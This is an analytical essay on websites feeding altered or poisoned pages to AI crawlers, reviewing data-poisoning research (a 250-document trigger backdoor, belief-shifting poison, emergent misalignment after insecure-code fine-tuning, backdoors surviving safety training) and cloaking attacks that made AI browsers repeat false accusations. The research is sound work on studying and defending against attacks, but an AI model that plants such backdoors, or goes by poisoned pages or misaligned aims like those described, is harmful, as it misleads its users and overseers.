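Before most of these tools existed, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied a related problem in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They looked at image datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. Some of the domains on the lists had expired, and anyone could buy them and put up different pictures. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. They called this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who later used it would get different content from the same address. A site that serves altered pages to crawlers also provides different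 content at the same address, but to different visitors at the same time.

For the image datasets, the remedy was for the compiler to publish a hash of each original image, so that users could discard anything that didn't match. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted this. The check also discards images that changed for innocent reasons. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals. The method can't work for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with, because the first copy anyone stores may already be altered.

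A developer could instead fetch a page in two ways and compare the copies. In the Hacker News discussion *Poison Fountain*, begun by atomic128 in January 2026, one commenter describes how this would work on a newspaper. The developer buys an ordinary subscription, reads articles through an automated browser, and checks them against what the crawler collected. This is a serious problem for any tool that relies on recognising crawlers, since the site has to send real pages to its readers. The developer would need to check only a few pages from each site to expose an owner who alters all of them. But unaltered pages also vary between visits, and a copy with one wrong number may differ from the original by less than two unaltered copies differ from each other. The second fetch also requires a crawler that poses as a reader, which is a large part of what site owners are complaining about.

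Excluding known sources takes less work than examining pages. The three addresses that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl had all appeared on Reddit, so a developer who read the same posts could have excluded them. However, the two undisclosed Iocaine sites supplied 88.5% of the tool output that the researchers found. Blocking Poison Fountain's own address also does not block other sites that relay its pages under their own addresses.

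Developers can also give more weight to sources with a good reputation. This should work against websites that exist only to spread poison, because few other sites link to them. It won't help when a respected site sends crawlers altered pages, and it penalises honest but little-known sites. Carlini and colleagues consider any choice of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". They suggest relying on agreement between sources, so that a developer would accept an image and its caption only if the pair appeared on many different websites. Applied to text, this would throw out much of what makes the web worth crawling, since original reporting and specialist knowledge often appear in only one place.

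None of these methods tests whether a page is true. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers check facts, test what programs do, and confirm that the software libraries a program uses exist. The library check is easy to automate, but it would reject a larger share of real code than of poisoned code. In the researchers' test, 10.0% of the real code in The Stack referred to a library that the check couldn't find, compared with only 3.0% of Poison Fountain's code.

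Checking facts is harder to automate, though perhaps not as hard as it looks. A commenter in atomic128's discussion posted some of Poison Fountain's code and challenged others to find the main error at a glance. The code gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too high, and subtracts a satellite's altitude where it should add it. Few people would notice the wrong radius while skimming, but anyone who looked it up would find the error.

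Developers can also reject a source after checking only a few of its pages. If 68% of a source's pages are defective, the chance that five random pages are all sound is 0.32⁵, or about one in 300. Even a checker that missed the problem in half of the defective pages would flag at least one of the five about seven times in eight. The developer would have to set the threshold for rejection carefully, because genuine pages contain mistakes too. This approach should work well against a site that relays Poison Fountain to every crawler. It should work badly against an owner who plants one wrong number in every fiftieth article, though that owner contributes very little poison.

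Finally, developers can pay for the data. One commenter compares poison to the copy protection on films and music, because companies that take the text without paying get an altered version. A licence removes the reason for deception when the owner's complaint is about consent or money. It wouldn't satisfy the makers of Poison Fountain, who say they want to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity.

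## Whether altered pages change a trained model

Altered pages that get into a training corpus could change a model in three ways. They could plant a backdoor, so the model misbehaves when a particular phrase appears and otherwise behaves normally. They could shift a belief, so the model favours one answer on one subject, such as which of two car makers is better. Or they could make the model slightly worse at everything. Campaigners and reporters often take evidence of one effect as evidence of another, but each requires different pages.

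| Effect | Where it shows | What the pages must have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Only after a trigger | The trigger and the behaviour that follows it |
| Shifted belief | On one subject | The same claim |
| General loss of quality | Everywhere | Nothing in particular, but there must be a lot of them |

Nobody seems to have published a study that trains a model on the output of Nepenthes, Iocaine, Poison Fountain or any similar tool. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced some of that output into Common Crawl and FineWeb but did not train a model on it. The evidence comes from poison that researchers designed themselves, usually with one narrow aim.

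### The 250-document backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They trained half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half all had fewer than 7 billion parameters and were trained on 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

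Every poisoned document had the same three parts:

1. Up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document.
2. The trigger, which was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets.
3. Between 400 and 900 tokens of random gibberish.

The researchers tried to make the models write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in their input. They gave each model 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. A rise of 50 is enough for a reader to notice. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 at all four model sizes when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

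The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data. For example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly used 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). At that rate, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of this length instead of 250.

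It isn't clear why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned text. Another likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so even a large amount of it includes very little that contradicts what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

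Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass a model's safety training. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but the backdoor weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

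The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge corpus. In post-training, they fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example conversations to turn it into a helpful assistant, and often train it further on people's preferences between answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had found that a similar gibberish backdoor survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data. However, those models were pretrained on only about 5% as much text as a full training run would use.

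### From 250 documents to "a few bad pages"

Nolan (2025) explained in Fortune that the poisoned models would misbehave when given a specific phrase or pattern. People discussing Poison Fountain tend to leave this detail out. SC Media reports that the project draws on research in which a small amount of malicious data "can significantly impair an AI model". According to Red Hot Cyber, the project's supporters believe Anthropic's research confirmed that modern AI systems are easy to subvert.

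The poisoned models in the 250-document experiment weren't ruined. They wrote normally unless the trigger appeared, and the researchers would not have counted the attack as a success otherwise. The experiment therefore doesn't support what seems to be the argument for poisoning, that a few bad pages can ruin a model because 250 documents can change a model of any size and websites can easily serve that many. This would be true even if every poisoned page got into a training corpus, which is much harder than serving the page.

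The 250 documents also all contained the same association, whereas Poison Fountain's pages contain many different ones. One page has a program with a reversed condition, another describes a baseball team that doesn't exist, and another gives the wrong radius for the Earth. About 170 out of 250 of these pages contain errors, and hardly any of the errors agree with one another.

If an error that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found once in 2,000 pages kept recurring at that rate, a corpus would need about 500,000 of the feed's pages to contain it 250 times. Many errors probably never recur. In the backdoor experiment, even 100 repetitions of one lesson weren't enough.

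Correct statements in the training data also outnumber most of the errors. A large corpus gives the Earth's correct radius many times, for example, and a model learns to predict what usually comes next. A few pages with the wrong radius won't change its prediction much, especially if other poisoned pages give different wrong numbers.

Repeating a few errors many times would probably make them more effective, but also much easier to filter out.

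### Shifting a belief

A page can affect a model without a trigger if enough other pages make the same claim. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the researchers tested this with three pairs of rival companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers that all favoured the same company, for reasons such as safety or cost. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

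The researchers pretrained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations (instruction tuning). To measure bias towards the chosen company, they compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring that company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would give the higher probability to the answer favouring the chosen company 50% of the time.

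The table shows how many percentage points each poisoned model moved towards the chosen company, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
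| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the amount of poison seems to matter more than its share of the data, as it did for the backdoor. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% poison got about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% got about 280,000. The smaller model moved 9.5 points and the larger one 11.1. With ten times as much poison, they moved 18.6 and 17.6 points.

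This took a lot of repetition. If each question and answer was about 60 tokens long, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on each of the 40 pairs roughly 200 times at the lowest poison rate and over 20,000 times at the highest.

Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, particularly in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the 65-million model kept about 40% of its shift and the 1.3-billion model kept about 14%. The test used only three pairs of companies and 20 questions for each, so the 2.6 points that remained in the largest model could be noise. The 709-million model, for example, ended up with a smaller shift at the highest poison rate than at the lowest.

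The researchers also removed labels such as "User" and "Assistant" from the poison, which made it more like ordinary web text. The 1.3-billion model still moved 18.2 points before tuning, but after tuning it was 0.3 points less favourable to the chosen company than the clean model.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues found more lasting effects in 2024. They poisoned models on 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether Texas is larger than California. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the models still favoured the planted answers after post-training. The two experiments used different claims and different tuning data, and it's hard to say which difference explains the disagreement. Both tested models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

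None of the tools site owners use on crawlers seems designed to teach a model one particular claim. Markov text contains almost no claims, and Poison Fountain rarely repeats a claim.

### General loss of quality

People who want to "ruin" a model usually mean that it should get worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this more directly. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data contained poison, then tested both on clean text. Their measure of damage was:

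Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If the clean model scores 20 and the poisoned one scores 21, the damage is 0.05, or 5%. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poison's share of the training data, and C and a are numbers the researchers fitted to their results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as poison becomes rarer. If a is 2, cutting the poison's share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. If a is 1, the damage falls to a tenth, and if a is 0.5, it falls to just under a third.

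Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a would normally be 2 if poison changed the training process smoothly and the clean model were already the best possible. Small changes to such a model would barely worsen it. But the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training length.

To explain this, the researchers built a much simpler statistical model in which some of the most informative examples are very rare. Plenty of clean data about every feature dilutes the poison, but if each feature has only a few clean examples, they can't outweigh even one poisoned example, and the damage usually fades more slowly. In one version of the model, the exponent is 1 with plenty of clean data and 0.5 without it.

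This simpler model isn't a language model, and Halder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the assumptions linking the two. But it suggests an exception to the point about competition. A false radius for the Earth competes with the correct figure on thousands of pages, while a false date for a village festival may have no competition if only one website covers the festival. A flawed copy of an article is therefore probably more likely to mislead a model if the subject is obscure.

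Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than researchers who study backdoors, because they were looking for overall damage. The altered pages that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found at disclosed addresses made up only about one in 23 million of Common Crawl's pages. As a hypothetical example, suppose a corpus with 1% poison raised a model's perplexity by 10%. Poison at one part in 23 million would then raise it by about 0.00004% if the rise were proportional to the share of poison (an exponent of 1), or by about 0.02% if it grew with the square root of the share (an exponent of 0.5). If the true number of altered pages were a thousand times higher, the rises would be about 0.04% and 0.7%.

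These are rough guesses, because Halder and colleagues warn that the power law may not hold for very small shares of poison. Average perplexity could also miss damage limited to one subject, such as errors about a single software library.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues provide some evidence that models can be trained on a lot of gibberish and still write normally. In their main backdoor test, about 100 million tokens of the training data were imitation conversations in which a trigger was followed by random characters. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than the clean ones. However, the trigger marked where gibberish would appear, and a crawler maze has no such marker. A model might still learn to distinguish Markov text from normal text by its odd style, but nobody seems to have tested this.

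### Model collapse

Some people who run mazes hope the gibberish will cause "model collapse", which Shumailov and colleagues described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to write a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on. Rare words and facts disappeared first, and the later models produced repetitive nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

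In that experiment, each model's output replaced nearly all of the original data. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every generation, the models deteriorated much less.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues took this further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), pointing out that developers usually add new data to what they already have. They compared the two approaches in linear regression, a simple statistical method in which the error can be calculated exactly. If each generation replaces the data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the tenth has ten times as much as the first. If the data accumulates, the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third adds a ninth, and so on:

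1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The total error therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first generation, however long the process continues.

Dohmatob and colleagues were less reassuring in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). Also using regression, they found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the earlier result because Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses only if its errors keep growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues also count a model whose errors stop shrinking.

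Scattered junk pages don't create the loop that Shumailov and colleagues studied. A Markov chain that rearranges the *Iliad* isn't repeating a language model's output, and its pages add to the web's real text without replacing it. Decoy pages written by a language model, such as those in Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, are a closer match. But they're presumably a tiny part of the machine-written text online, so if model collapse becomes a problem, mazes are unlikely to be the main cause.

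### Whether wrong code could make a model less safe

About half of Poison Fountain's output is computer code, and training on bad code can change how a model behaves outside coding. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, with answers that included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or attitudes, compared with none of the original model's answers.

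This result somewhat weakens the argument that varied errors can't reinforce one another. The 6,000 programs differed but shared the same general kind of fault, and the model learned something general from them. Enough of Poison Fountain's errors could conceivably make a model more prone to logical errors in the same way, though they won't teach it any single false fact.

There is reason to doubt that Poison Fountain would make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chatbot on nothing but bad examples, whereas Poison Fountain's pages would be a tiny part of the pretraining data, and post-training would follow.

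Second, the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model didn't become misaligned in other conversations. Most of Poison Fountain's code doesn't come with a conversation in which an assistant deceives someone, so a program with two swapped branches looks like a mistake rather than an attempt to hurt the user.

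Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested a more direct attack on safety in pretraining. Their poisoned documents showed an assistant complying with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than the clean ones after ordinary safety training. But the poisoned models often became incoherent when a prompt contained the trigger. The researchers suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the full behaviour, so a stronger model might be more vulnerable.

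Attacks on safety have worked better in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Zhang, Rando and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived later safety training.

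This difference matters because a website's pages mostly end up in pretraining data. Developers often check their fine-tuning data by hand, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues note, so a poisoned page is less likely to get into it. The risk would be greater for a developer who fine-tuned a model on unchecked code from the web.

Researchers could test much of this directly by training two otherwise identical models, one of them with a known share of Poison Fountain's output in its training data, and comparing their coding, factual accuracy and safety before and after post-training. In the experiment on company preferences, pretraining a 1.3-billion-parameter model took roughly nine hours on four GPU servers, so many research groups could easily afford a first test at that size.

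## Who else is harmed

Site owners usually aim altered pages at the companies that train AI models. Besides readers mistaken for bots, these pages can harm people who depend on programs that fetch web pages, including chatbot users, historians, blind readers, and AI developers unconnected to the large companies. The harm to each group depends mostly on which crawlers get the altered page and whether its content is false.

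### People who ask AI systems questions

When someone asks a chatbot about a recent or obscure subject, it often searches the web, opens a few pages and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model works directly from that text, so altered pages don't face the obstacles that keep them from changing a trained model. A page doesn't have to get through a curation pipeline, and its claim doesn't have to appear hundreds of times. A wrong oven temperature can reach a cook within seconds if the chatbot opens the page itself, or within hours if a search engine has to index the page first.

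The hot-dog ranking is the best-known test of this. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published it in February 2026. Schneier on Security reports that Google's AI tools and ChatGPT were repeating it within a day, though Claude wasn't fooled. The chatbots sometimes noted that it might be a joke, but they seemed to take it more seriously for a while after Germain added "this is not satire".

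In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain explains that the made-up hot-dog ranking was on a personal website with little traffic. During the interview, the host searched Google for the best hula-hooping traffic police, another subject Germain had made up, and got an AI summary praising them. After a Business Insider journalist published a rival hot-dog ranking, the AI answer still named Germain as champion, which Germain thinks was mainly because several other pages had by then repeated the original claim. A false page is therefore most dangerous when few other pages cover its subject, as with the manual for a little-used program or a village club's opening hours.

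The other well-known case started on Reddit. Members of r/poisonai post absurd news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it, and AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) puts the group's following at 46,000. One post announced that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after catching it from JD Vance, who had supposedly died at the age of 205. Later that month, the search engine DuckDuckGo was showing users an AI summary stating that both men had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames both the campaign and the AI for combining its sources poorly.

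AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) reports that the summary cited an article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. WKNA49 had retold the joke as news. In the Reddit post, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. relied on an article he had written in red crayon at 14. In the WKNA49 version, quoted in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, this became "literature Kennedy produced during his youth". The retelling made the joke much harder to recognise. DuckDuckGo said its tool had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer.

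In both cases, people and crawlers could read the same text, so neither involved an altered page. The cases show how a false page can get into an answer, but not what happens when a site gives the false version only to crawlers.

There is less evidence on crawler-only pages, and some of it comes from a company that sells AI security. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a website about an invented designer. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI visitors got a profile accusing the designer of sabotaging products. Atlas, OpenAI's browser, repeated the accusations, as did other AI tools. SPLX also asked Atlas to score five invented job candidates, one of whom had a page that showed AI visitors an exaggerated CV. That candidate came first with 88 out of 100, but last with 26 when Atlas scored the CVs that human visitors would see.

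These small demonstrations involved people who don't exist, so no other pages contradicted the false ones. Chen, Chen and Karray ran a broader test on real sites. They had six language models answer questions from the version of a page that a site gave to AI visitors and from the version it gave to browsers, then compared the answers. As a baseline, they compared answers from two ordinary browser visits. When the site had replaced the main text for AI visitors, the answers differed in important ways 31 to 60 percentage points more often than in the baseline.

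Refusing the AI visitor changed the answers even more often, by 83 to 100 points. This doesn't mean refusal is worse for the person asking, because the test measured whether an answer changed, not whether it was false. A chatbot can also at least tell the user that a site refused it.

Someone who follows the link under a chatbot's answer will usually get the real page and see the right temperature. They may well conclude that the chatbot made up the wrong one. But many people won't check. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who got an AI summary were about half as likely to click on a search result. Other readers can't report the mistake to the site either, because it isn't on the public page.

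One error can also affect the answers to many different questions. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines AI agents that search the web repeatedly and write long reports. The agents often relied on the same few public pages for different questions about a topic. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set comparing products. If a site that agents rely on this heavily served them a flawed copy, the error could appear in many reports.

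Some of these uses don't involve training. Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* describes how its writer gives an AI editing tool a list of each article's sources so that it can check the facts. If one of those sources served a flawed copy, the tool might flag a correct sentence as a mistake.

Deliberately false pages are probably rare on popular sites. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray found that between 3.2% and 4.6% of 4,705 popular sites gave different content to visitors with AI names, but 2.9% also did this to a bot with an unfamiliar name. Most of the different content was a shorter or alternative version of the same page. The researchers couldn't see pages that sites reserve for verified AI crawlers, and small sites may be more likely to run mazes. Advertising probably puts chatbot users at much greater risk than deliberately false pages do. Germain found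 AI tools repeating self-promotional claims about medical products and retirement accounts from pages that were open to everyone.

### Search users, archives and researchers

*Poisoning Well* describes several precautions Heydon Pickering took to keep the scrambled articles out of search results. Besides the "nofollow" links, he put a "noindex" tag on each scrambled page, which asks search engines to leave it out, and added a robots.txt rule that forbids Google's crawler from fetching these pages. At least one search index still contains the scrambled version of *Poisoning Well*, which has the same title as the original and begins "Pseudosuit of the confused pressing issues". Pickering's note explaining the scrambled copies is on the readable page, so someone who reached the scrambled one from a search result wouldn't see it.

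Nobody is likely to believe this particular text, but a scrambled article in search results still wastes people's time, and a copy with a few plausible errors could mislead them. The index must also have missed or ignored Pickering's request to leave the page out, so an owner can't rely on these precautions with every search engine. Seiden and colleagues found that chatbots often get their information from search indexes, so an altered page in an index can affect chatbot users too.

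The harm to archives lasts longer. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, saves web pages so that people can see what a site published in the past. If its crawler receives an altered page, a historian may later take that page as evidence of what the site told its readers. Blocking the crawler would at least leave an obvious gap. Nobody seems to have counted the altered pages in the Internet Archive.

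Common Crawl certainly has some altered pages, though the known ones are a tiny share of its collection. A researcher who samples billions of pages to study how people use a word probably won't notice them. The problem could be much bigger for someone studying how one newspaper covered an election, because every page Common Crawl holds from that newspaper might be altered.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has long defended automated access to public web pages because search engines, journalists, researchers and archives depend on it. This is a good argument against treating every automated visitor as hostile, but it doesn't mean a site must give its pages to AI companies. An owner could let archives in and keep training crawlers out if the server can tell them apart.

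In practice, many sites don't make that distinction. When Chen, Chen and Karray used the name of Common Crawl's crawler, 25.3% of popular sites refused them. The refusal rate was 23.1% for python-requests, a programming tool that researchers often use, and only 5.7% for an unfamiliar research bot. Sites may refuse the real Common Crawl less often, since it can prove its identity by its IP addresses. These figures measure refusals, but they suggest which visitors would get altered pages if the same sites started serving them.

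Common Crawl is also difficult to classify, because historians and AI developers download the same files. A site that gives it altered pages to keep AI developers from training on the real ones also gives those altered pages to everyone else who uses the archive.

### Disabled readers

Blind people often use screen readers, programs that use a page's code to read its text aloud. A trap link that is tiny or the same colour as the background may be invisible on the screen, but a screen reader can still announce it. Someone who follows the link may end up in a maze, and the site may then classify them as a bot.

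In the forum discussion *Devs say AI crawlers dominate traffic, forcing blocks on entire countries* (2025), one commenter raised this objection to nearly invisible links, and another replied that the links could lead to a page that robots.txt forbids. That would protect search engines that obey robots.txt, but not blind readers, whose browsers don't check it.

Web developers can mark a trap link so that screen readers and keyboard navigation skip it, but crawlers can look for the same marks. A site owner may have to choose between a trap that is easier for crawlers to avoid and one that catches blind readers. Nobody seems to have published a test of these traps with people who use screen readers.

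ShieldFont alters the article itself, so a blind cook using a screen reader could hear "sand" where sighted readers see "salt". TechSpot describes an experimental feature meant to prevent this, but the feature has to put the real words somewhere software can read them, and a crawler could try to read them too.

The font may also mislead people with no disability. Translation tools and copy-and-paste normally use the text in the code. A Portuguese speaker who translates the English recipe would probably get sand as well.

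### Smaller AI developers

Some site owners serve altered pages because they are angry at companies like OpenAI, but the clearest evidence of such pages in training data comes from open datasets. This is partly because outsiders can search open datasets but not OpenAI's, and partly because open developers depend heavily on Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset, and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

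A large company can also run its own crawlers, buy licences and pay people to investigate suspicious sources. A university group that trains on FineWeb mostly gets whatever FineWeb's makers kept. FineWeb's filters are also public, so someone who wants to poison the data can see what they check for. But openness makes repairs easier too. Researchers have identified the gibberish page about the Red Sox in FineWeb, so anyone who uses the dataset can now delete it, which outsiders can't do with a private corpus.

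Developers of models for smaller languages may be more vulnerable because they have less text. Five thousand altered pages would make up 0.0005% of a corpus of a billion English pages, but 0.5% of a corpus of a million pages in a smaller language. The smaller corpus would also have fewer accurate pages to contradict any false claims, and its developers might need the text too much to discard doubtful pages.

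This argument is about what could happen, since there seem to be no measurements for these languages. The filters in the study of planted comments, for example, discard any page that their software rates less than 65% likely to be English. The makers of altered pages also work mostly in English, which probably gives other languages some protection for now. ShieldFont handles only English, but a Markov-chain maze can work in any language because its owner chooses the source text.

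### The site owner

Serving altered pages can also hurt the site itself. Scrunch (2026), a company that promotes separate web pages for AI systems, says Google's rules forbid deceptive cloaking, in which a site gives Google's crawler a different page from the one people get. Scrunch therefore advises clients not to give Google's crawler different content. It also says that no AI-only platform had a rule against cloaking as of February 2026.

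A site that sends Googlebot gibberish could easily fall in Google's rankings, even though its owner isn't trying to raise them. Even without a penalty, Google can't send people to a recipe if the copy in its index is nonsense. The hidden links that lead to a maze may also cause trouble, because Google objects to hidden or misleading links, as a commenter on Hacker News pointed out. Another replied that the major search crawlers identify themselves and follow robots.txt, so a site can keep them away from the trap. Pickering planned to watch whether one popular article fell in Google's results, but *Poisoning Well* doesn't report what happened.

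Owners may also lose visibility in AI answers. A chatbot that gets gibberish from a cooking site will presumably use a recipe from another site and link there instead. This doesn't matter to an owner who wants nothing to do with AI, but it could seriously hurt a business that relies on new customers finding it.

Plausible errors could be worse for a site's owner than gibberish because a chatbot may attribute them to the site. DuckDuckGo's AI answers always link to one or two sources, according to its help pages. If a cooking site gives crawlers the wrong oven temperature, an answer may repeat it with the site's name right underneath.

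### What reduces these harms

The simplest precaution is to serve real pages to verified search, archive and live-retrieval crawlers. Some sites already distinguish verified crawlers from impostors. When Chen, Chen and Karray tested Anthropic's real fetcher on pages that had blocked their imitation of it, it retrieved 77% of them. Exempting verified crawlers protects most search users, many chatbot users and the site's search ranking. It doesn't help people whose AI tools pose as ordinary browsers, or researchers who can't verify their crawlers.

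Serving an altered page to a crawler that accepts refusal has no advantage over refusing it, and it makes the answer its user gets worse. The usual reason for serving altered pages, that refused crawlers improve their disguises, doesn't apply to such a crawler. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reports a test in which ChatGPT's fetcher stopped when robots.txt disallowed it. Cloudflare then removed the rule and showed the fetcher a block page, and it stopped again without coming back in disguise.

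Owners can also keep the maze at separate addresses that robots.txt disallows. Compliant search engines, training crawlers and Common Crawl will then stay out, so their users and the developers of open datasets won't get the maze's pages. This depends on companies' policies, which can change. By autumn 2026, ChatGPT's fetcher was no longer requesting robots.txt. Even without checking robots.txt, a live-retrieval crawler that opens one recipe for one person is unlikely to enter a separate maze. That person has no such protection if the site replaces the recipe itself.

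Factually accurate decoy pages, like those Cloudflare tries to produce for AI Labyrinth, reduce the harm when the other precautions fail. A chatbot that gets an article about volcanoes can't find the oven temperature, but it doesn't get a false one, and an AI developer gets usable text. However, an archive still ends up with a misleading record of what the site published, and the site's owner still loses visibility.

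Finally, owners can label altered pages. A visible note helps people who arrive by accident, including screen-reader users. Pickering uses one, and undid an early change that linked the scrambled pages to one another, for fear of confusing human visitors. A label might help chatbot users too. Germain's false claim that the ranking wasn't satire seemed to affect how chatbots treated it, so a statement that a page is nonsense might have the opposite effect. But the label can disappear when someone copies or rewrites the text, much as WKNA49 retold the rabies story without the clues that it was a joke.

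| Precaution | Whom it protects | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Real pages for verified crawlers | Most search users, many chatbot users, archives if exempted, and the site's ranking | Visitors that can't prove who they are |
| A separate maze that robots.txt disallows | People who rely on compliant crawlers, and developers who use Common Crawl | People who follow trap links, and crawlers that ignore the file |
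| True decoys | Chatbot users and AI developers, from false claims | Missing answers, misleading archives and lost visibility |
| Clear labels | People who reach the page, and perhaps chatbot users | Copies that leave out the label |

An owner who only wants to keep crawlers busy can use true text as decoys, label it, exempt verified search engines and keep the pages behind robots.txt, though combining these measures makes the maze easier to recognise. The first two don't suit an owner who wants to damage a model, because true text contains no errors and a label makes errors easy to filter out. That owner can still exempt verified search engines and use robots.txt, but anyone whose crawler does receive the poisoned pages gets false text that its author has tried to make convincing.

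## Whether a site owner may deceive a crawler, morally and legally

Site owners who serve altered pages often see it as self-defence. Eric Bailey, in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, recalls feeling numb after learning that OpenAI had collected the blog's text without asking. Bailey calls robots.txt a social contract that AI companies have deliberately broken, expects crawlers to get around any block, and wants to plant text that makes models less reliable. LowEndBox, a site about cheap web hosting, concedes that the maze generator Iocaine may seem "dubiously ethical" but argues that it defends sites against people who behave unethically. OSnews asks why people should respect corporations that don't respect them.

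None of them sets out the argument in full, but it seems to need five premises:

1. The owner refused the crawler.
2. The crawler's operator ignored a refusal it should have honoured.
3. The owner doesn't owe the operator a true answer.
4. Deception is a necessary and proportionate response.
5. The harm falls on the operator that ignored the refusal.

### Whether robots.txt is a refusal

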